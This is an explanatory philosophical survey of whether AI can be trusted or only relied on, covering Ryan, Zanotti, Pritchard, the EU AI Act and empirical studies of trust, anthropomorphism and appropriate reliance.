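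The expert group's guidelines set seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

- people can oversee the system and still make their own decisions
- the system is safe and technically robust
- it protects people's privacy, and those who run it manage data properly
- it is transparent about how it works and what it can do
- it treats people fairly and doesn't discriminate against any group
- it benefits society and the environment
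- someone is accountable for what it does

In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) base their defence of the phrase "trustworthy AI" on this list of seven requirements. They start by asking what the idea is useful for, instead of choosing a theory of trust and applying it to machines. Accuracy comes under just one of the requirements, technical robustness and safety. They quote Ryan's call for "reliable AI" and object that reliability leaves out fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. They make the same objection to philosophers who accept trust in AI but base it only on performance.

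Their example is software that detects skin cancer from images. In tests, such systems do as well as doctors and often better. But some are much worse at detecting cancer on dark skin, and developers can easily cause such failures by training a system on too few images of the people affected. Because the software is opaque, it is also hard to decide who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis and how much doctors should rely on its output when choosing treatment.

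The failures on dark skin don't count much against Ryan, because he can say the software is unreliable for those patients. The problems of opacity and oversight are better examples, since software could diagnose everyone accurately and still leave patients with no say in their treatment. But policymakers could ask for "reliable, fair and transparent AI" without mentioning trust, so Zanotti and colleagues also need to explain why this combination should be called trustworthiness.

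Zanotti and colleagues think trust in AI and trust in people are separate notions with a common core. Both require reliability and something ethical, and both give a vulnerable person some assurance. Suppose you climb a rickety ladder while your colleague Jessie holds it. You can't be certain that Jessie will hold on, but you have some assurance because Jessie is morally obliged not to let you fall on purpose. Zanotti and colleagues accept that AI has no such obligations, but they think fairness, transparency and human oversight can give its users a similar kind of assurance.

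The comparison is weakest on this last point. Jessie can recognise the obligation and act on it. When testers find that a system is fair, they give users more evidence about how it will behave, which is the kind of evidence users already had when they knew it was reliable. Human oversight adds something different, but that assurance comes from the person overseeing the system.

Zanotti and colleagues say they are distinguishing two concepts of trust, not stretching one to fit AI. In their view, only trust in people requires goodwill or moral obligations. They argue that AI, unlike lifts or thermostats, needs a separate concept because it often works independently and opaquely on decisions with large effects on people's lives.

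Another charge is that calling AI trustworthy takes responsibility away from humans, so it would be better to expand the idea of reliance to include ethics. Zanotti and colleagues reply that this could backfire, because people might then treat ethical problems as something for designers to fix by technical means. But their own notion of trustworthy AI seems to carry the same risk, because it also makes ethical requirements part of what a good system is. Song and colleagues add that people, not algorithms, presumably meet requirements such as accountability and data governance. For example, it's hard to see how skin-cancer software could be accountable in the way that the hospital using it can be.

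*Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) offers critics an alternative to the two-concept view. They can drop the assumption that talk of trust in AI is literal. If it is a metaphor, it can be useful even if AI has no goodwill. The drawback is that the central term of the European guidelines would then be a metaphor.

### Choosing a concept and a word

Juri Viehoff's *Making Trust Safe for AI* treats the dispute as a problem of conceptual engineering, deciding what a concept should cover by asking what people need it for. Viehoff wants a concept of trust that differs from reliance, has explanatory power, fits emotional reactions such as feeling betrayed, and allows for distrust. He concludes that if everyone shared a concept of trust and understood how they were using it, it wouldn't matter whether the concept covered machines.

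One account he discusses, by the philosopher Philip Nickel, divides the elements of trust between the system and its designers. On this account, a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool if she gives it discretion over something valuable and expects it to serve its purpose. If it fails, she blames the designers. Ryan would say that she relies on the tool and trusts the designers. He and Nickel may disagree here only about which relationship to call "trust".

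In practice people don't share a single concept of trust, so the choice of word may affect what they believe. Viehoff still finds the arguments against trust in machines indecisive, partly because talk of trust can help shape norms about who is responsible. Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, worries more about how such talk affects public opinion. She thinks that when expert committees and public bodies call AI "trustworthy", they encourage people to attribute human characteristics to it. Hearing the claim repeatedly may also make it seem true.

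Deroy considers whether officials could justify calling AI "trustworthy" on the grounds that the public already thinks of it that way. Officials do sometimes follow everyday categories, as when they talk about wine differently from heroin although both are addictive. But she argues that people's beliefs about AI may not be consistent enough for officials to follow. She also suggests that people who readily say "I trust my car" may find it odder to say "the car is trustworthy". If she is right, Kelp and Simion's example of the well-maintained car is better evidence that people trust machines than that machines are trustworthy.

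Freiman shares some of these worries but expects people to keep using the phrase. He would like scholars to study how trust forms in a democracy and what public distrust reveals about power. He also discusses Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong, who think people should ultimately trust the democratic and political culture around AI products, not the products themselves.

Zanotti has since changed his position. The 2023 paper defended both trust in AI and the word "trustworthy", but in *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* (2025) he argues that AI ethics shouldn't aim to make people trust AI. His reasons are that trust depends on many things that have little to do with how trustworthy a system is, that some common ways of encouraging it are ethically questionable, and that trust may lead people to stop monitoring systems whose risks are serious and often unknown.

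This change is awkward because the 2023 paper defined trustworthiness as what something must have for people to be justified in trusting it. If a system has that property, one might ask why people shouldn't trust it. One possible answer is that some systems remain trustworthy only because people keep checking them, and the 2023 paper did call for constant assessment of systems that can't be made transparent. But then "trustworthy AI" includes AI that people are supposed to keep monitoring. Ryan could accept such AI as a goal and object only to calling it trustworthy.

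### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the word "trustworthy" without defining it. Article 1 lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI as one purpose of the Act, and the preamble refers to the expert group's seven requirements as non-binding principles. The binding rules are more specific, and for high-risk systems, such as many used in hiring, they include requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. These duties fall mainly on the companies that provide the systems and the organisations that use them, although Schneier complained that the EU was trying to regulate AIs instead of the humans behind them.

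None of these duties depends on whether AI can be trusted. A court could decide that a company failed to provide for human oversight without taking a view on what trust is. Judges might look to Article 1 when another provision is unclear, but they would be trying to work out what protection the legislators intended, which wouldn't depend on whether software can have goodwill. The article on human oversight warns about people "over-relying" on a system's output but doesn't mention trust.

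## What studies of users show about trust and reliance

Psychologists can study how people treat AI without settling whether Ryan is right about trust, since people may treat a machine in ways that make little sense. Whether people are right to rely on AI as they do is a separate question that depends on how well the systems work and how people use them.

### Judging, trusting and following

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that people call trust in AI. Someone may judge that a system is trustworthy, may be willing to rely on it when the outcome is uncertain, or may follow its advice. Psychologists usually expect the judgement to lead to the willingness, and the willingness to the behaviour. But some people say they trust a system and then don't use it, perhaps because new technology makes them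 anxious or because the risk seems high. Others follow a system's advice although they say they have little trust in it.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments on everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. In the first, a language model wrote all the advice, but participants read that it came from either a model or a human philosopher. They rated the supposedly human advisers as more trustworthy, but the advice changed their minds just as much when they thought it came from AI.

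In the second experiment, participants first used a real model set up to give either sensible advice or inappropriate, off-topic advice. Neither this earlier performance nor the participants' ratings of the model's trustworthiness affected how persuasive its later advice was. In the third experiment, the model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, though absurd ones may have made the recommendation less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer separately, and only by whether it seems good enough.

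These results fit Ryan's distinction between trust and reliance fairly well, because people's opinion of the adviser doesn't explain how much they acted on the advice. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this "reliance without trust". But people can rate human advisers higher without distrusting AI. And someone who reads a piece of advice and agrees with it may not be relying on its source at all.

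In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) criticise studies that measure trust by how often programmers accept the code an assistant suggests. Some of these studies have co-authors at Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which sell AI and so have a commercial reason to treat use as a sign of trust. But many programmers use assistants whose accuracy they doubt, and a programmer with a deadline may accept code she would normally question.

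### What people say they trust

In the preprint *Trust in AI is not a conceptual confusion* (2026), Everett, Claessens and Ethan Landes report that participants said "I trust the AI" makes sense and sounds natural, but that "I trust the moon" and "I trust the number five" don't. They also suggest that people think AI can have good intentions.

How people talk about trusting AI is evidence about what "trust" means. Ryan can't ignore ordinary speech when it goes against him, because his own argument appeals to what people would say about a sexist employer or a broken lift. If competent speakers find "I trust the AI" natural, it is harder to call the idea nonsense.

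But the moon and the number five are weak comparisons, because nobody counts on a number to do anything. An alarm clock, or one of the cars that Kelp and Simion say people trust, would be a better test. If "I trust my alarm clock" sounds as natural as "I trust AI", then people who say they trust AI may see it only as a useful object. If they say it because they think AI means well, they may be wrong, and the finding would then support Ryan's worry that people attribute human character to machines. Everett and colleagues accept that the philosophical arguments could be correct even though people treat AI as something they can trust.

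People's own definitions of trust often cover things as well as people. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), a study of concepts of trust among Africans, asked respondents to describe briefly what trust meant to them. Of the 99 answers that described trust in some entity, 48 explicitly allowed for both humans and non-humans, while 29 mentioned only humans. The question didn't mention AI, but some answers did, so respondents may have had it in mind. One respondent defined trust as believing that someone is good and honest and will do no harm, or that something is safe and reliable. This respondent calls both trust but expects different things of people and objects, which is close to Ryan's distinction.

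### Moral trust and betrayal

In 2021, the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman built a questionnaire that divides trust in machines into two dimensions. Performance trust covers reliability and capability, with items such as "can count on" and "skilled". Moral trust covers sincerity and ethicality, with items such as "authentic" and "has integrity". Everett and colleagues cite a preprint on 20 AI systems which found that performance was the better indicator of overall trust for some systems, such as Google Maps, while morality was the better indicator for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

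Ryan would count performance trust as reliance. Moral trust looks more like what the affective and normative accounts describe, and if people have it, their attitude to AI goes beyond prediction. The questionnaire measures only whether people rate AI as if it had a moral character, not whether it has one. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because someone who says that a drone lacks integrity may be thinking of the army that bought it. Another questionnaire partly avoids this problem with a separate item on whether "the developers are trustworthy".

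There is little direct evidence on betrayal, which was Ryan's test. Everett and colleagues give sample items from twelve questionnaires, and none is about whether a system could betray its user. The closest is "The system is deceptive". Some researchers have adapted a game in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to return, with an AI as the second player. But an AI probably doesn't value money as people do, so it's unclear what it would mean for the AI to keep the money.

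A better experiment would test whether people feel betrayed or merely disappointed when an AI lets them down, but such experiments are hard to find. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* discusses the question but does not test it. It treats the idea of feeling betrayed by a car as nonsensical, but suggests that the line between objects and persons is less clear for AI that speaks human language. Even if people did feel betrayed by a chatbot, it might not have wronged them, just as the earthquake did not wrong Nguyen's survivor.

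### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested something close to Ryan's worry about anthropomorphism. In November 2024, they divided 470 US adults without AI expertise into four groups. Three groups each watched a video under five minutes long that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched no video. All participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

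| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video led people to attribute more of a mind to the models, though they still rated the models' emotional capacities low. It didn't make them trust the models' outputs more. They rated their trust at 4.31, compared with 4.77 for those who saw the tool video, and the other groups fell in between.

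In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from a fictional model called Theta. One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Chen and colleagues measured reliance by whether participants gave the same answer as Theta.

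They did so about 75% of the time, and the choice of video made no clear difference overall. But the machine video lowered agreement when Theta contradicted itself. People who had seen it agreed with 57% of those responses, compared with 62% across all the groups.

These results count against the idea that people who see a mind in a machine will trust it more. The machine video seems to have made people more alert to contradictions, which modestly supports Ryan's preference for plainer language. But Chen and colleagues didn't compare the word "trustworthy" with "reliable", and people answering trivia questions may behave differently from people who confide in a chatbot every evening.

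Other studies have mixed results. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie and Druga (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of fictional AI products. Overall, people were no more likely to trust a product described in human-like terms. *From tools to thieves* (2025), which collected the metaphors people use for AI, links warm and human-like views of AI with greater trust. The link could exist because people warm to systems they already find useful. Men in the study also trusted AI more but saw it as less human-like.

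Part of the difficulty may be that "human-like" is too broad a term. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes attributing intelligence to a model from attributing experience, such as emotions. A belief that a model reasons well is an obvious reason to take its tax advice, unlike a belief that it has feelings.

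Ryan also worried that talk of trustworthy AI lets people shift responsibility onto a product. Everett and colleagues cite a simulated drone-strike task in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI assisted them. This supports the worry about responsibility, but it doesn't show that calling AI "trustworthy" makes people feel even less responsible.

### Following advice often and following it well

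Reliance is appropriate when a person follows a system's correct advice and rejects its incorrect advice. Counting how often people follow the advice doesn't measure this. In an invented example, Anna and Ben each ask an assistant the same 100 yes-or-no tax questions, and it answers 80 correctly.

| | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Total followed | Final answers correct |
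|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
| Ben | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |

Anna follows the assistant more often than Ben but relies on it badly. She accepts 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, so she is no better than chance at telling them apart, and she would have done better to accept everything. Ben follows it less often but catches most of its mistakes.

Chen and colleagues' participants were more like Anna. They agreed with about 71% of Theta's correct answers and 80% of its incorrect ones. That difference may be due to chance, but they clearly missed most of the errors. The two rates imply they got about 45% of the questions right, which is worse than guessing. Real models are wrong much less often than Theta was, so this doesn't show how well people use them. But the overall agreement rate of 75% doesn't reveal how often participants accepted wrong answers.

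Many researchers aim for calibrated trust, which means trusting a system as much as it deserves. This isn't enough for appropriate reliance, because a user could know that an assistant is right 80% of the time and still not know which of its answers are wrong. People can also reach the right level of trust by luck. Baltes and colleagues explain that philosophers therefore distinguish trust that matches a system's performance from trust that rests on good evidence. Someone who reads convincing but forged test results has evidence for their trust, but that trust doesn't match how the system performs.

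Accuracy may not be enough to justify trust in an AI system. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* describes a hypothetical health insurer that uses a certified system to predict customers' risk of illness and raise their premiums. Customers have a reason to distrust the system even if its predictions are good, because overestimating their risk makes the insurer more money.

### Pritchard's case against trusting generative AI

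Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that generative AI deserves neither the trust people place in each other nor the trust they place in objects.

Pritchard starts with trust in a person as a source of information. He argues that this requires at least that the person present what they believe to be true. He borrows Jennifer Lackey's example of a teacher who is secretly a creationist but teaches evolution very well because it is her job. Her pupils can rely on what she tells them, but Pritchard thinks that a pupil who found out would feel betrayed. In his view, a language model can't meet the requirement because, like a thermometer, it doesn't understand its output and so can neither believe nor disbelieve it. This supports Ryan's claim that the kind of trust people place in each other isn't appropriate for AI, without relying on his premises about feeling and blame.

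Pritchard then considers whether generative AI deserves the kind of trust a skydiver has in a parachute. He thinks an object deserves trust only if it is safe, meaning it could not easily fail, which is different from having a high success rate. Pritchard says nobody should trust a parachute that opens 99% of the time if a design flaw means it nearly fails on every jump. He makes a similar point about knowledge. Given the odds, you can be almost certain that your lottery ticket has lost, but you don't know it until you read the result, because you would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently.

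Pritchard thinks generative AI resembles the flawed parachute. It usually gives accurate answers, but it sometimes invents facts and sources, and it usually retracts a mistake as soon as a user points it out. He takes this as a sign that the model is indifferent to truth, so it can easily produce false answers as well as true ones. He concludes that people can't gain knowledge simply by trusting a model, though they can if they check its answers.

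This is a problem for Ryan's preferred phrase, "reliable AI". If Pritchard is right, a system can have an excellent success rate and still need checking. Ryan claimed only that people can rely on AI, not that they always should, so Pritchard hasn't refuted him. But regulators would need to require more than a high success rate.

The parachute example may be convincing for the wrong reason. Most people would refuse a 1% chance of death whatever caused it, so the example doesn't show that safety matters separately from the odds. The odds of winning the lottery are extremely long, and it seems fine to rely on losing, as ticket buyers do when they keep paying into their pensions.

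Pritchard could answer with another of his cases, in which you would be appalled if someone tore up your lottery ticket because it was so unlikely to have won. But checking a ticket takes almost no effort, and tearing up a winning one could lose you a fortune. This suggests that whether to rely on something unchecked depends on the stakes and the effort of checking, as well as the odds. Sensible reliance may not require safety, even if knowledge does.

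### How easily current models fail

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related versions.

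Kelly and colleagues weren't testing Pritchard's argument, and the comparison between the two papers is the author's own. If a model counts the mugs correctly but fails on a second try or a similar picture, it could easily have failed the first time, which is close to what Pritchard means by unsafe.

The drop to 86% supports him less than it seems to, because any score below 100% falls when a model has to succeed several times. For example, a model with a 3% chance of failing on each try would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. The lower figure may therefore just reflect the ordinary error rate under a stricter rule. Kelly and colleagues also built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary text questions. Even among the top five models,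 the consistency score ranged from about 80% to 92%, so a single verdict on all generative AI seems too broad.

### Whether the models understand anything

Pritchard's argument about trust between persons, unlike his argument about objects, depends on whether language models understand what they produce. He says there is a general consensus that the models don't, but acknowledges some dissent and cites a 2023 survey of the debate by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer.

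His main reason is that models learn to mimic human reasoning from human text, and that mimicking reasoning isn't reasoning. But children also learn a good deal by imitation, so how a system learned something doesn't determine what it learned. Pritchard adds that changing an image too slightly for people to notice can ruin a model's description of it. This is good evidence that models don't see as people do, but they might still understand text in their own way.

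Kelly and colleagues mention that AI has contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the motion of fluids, but that leading models still make mistakes when counting coffee mugs. People who judge understanding by simple cases will probably side with Pritchard, while those who think such mathematics requires understanding probably won't. If the models do understand, they might meet Pritchard's condition by presenting what they believe to be true, but Ryan would still require goodwill or openness to blame.
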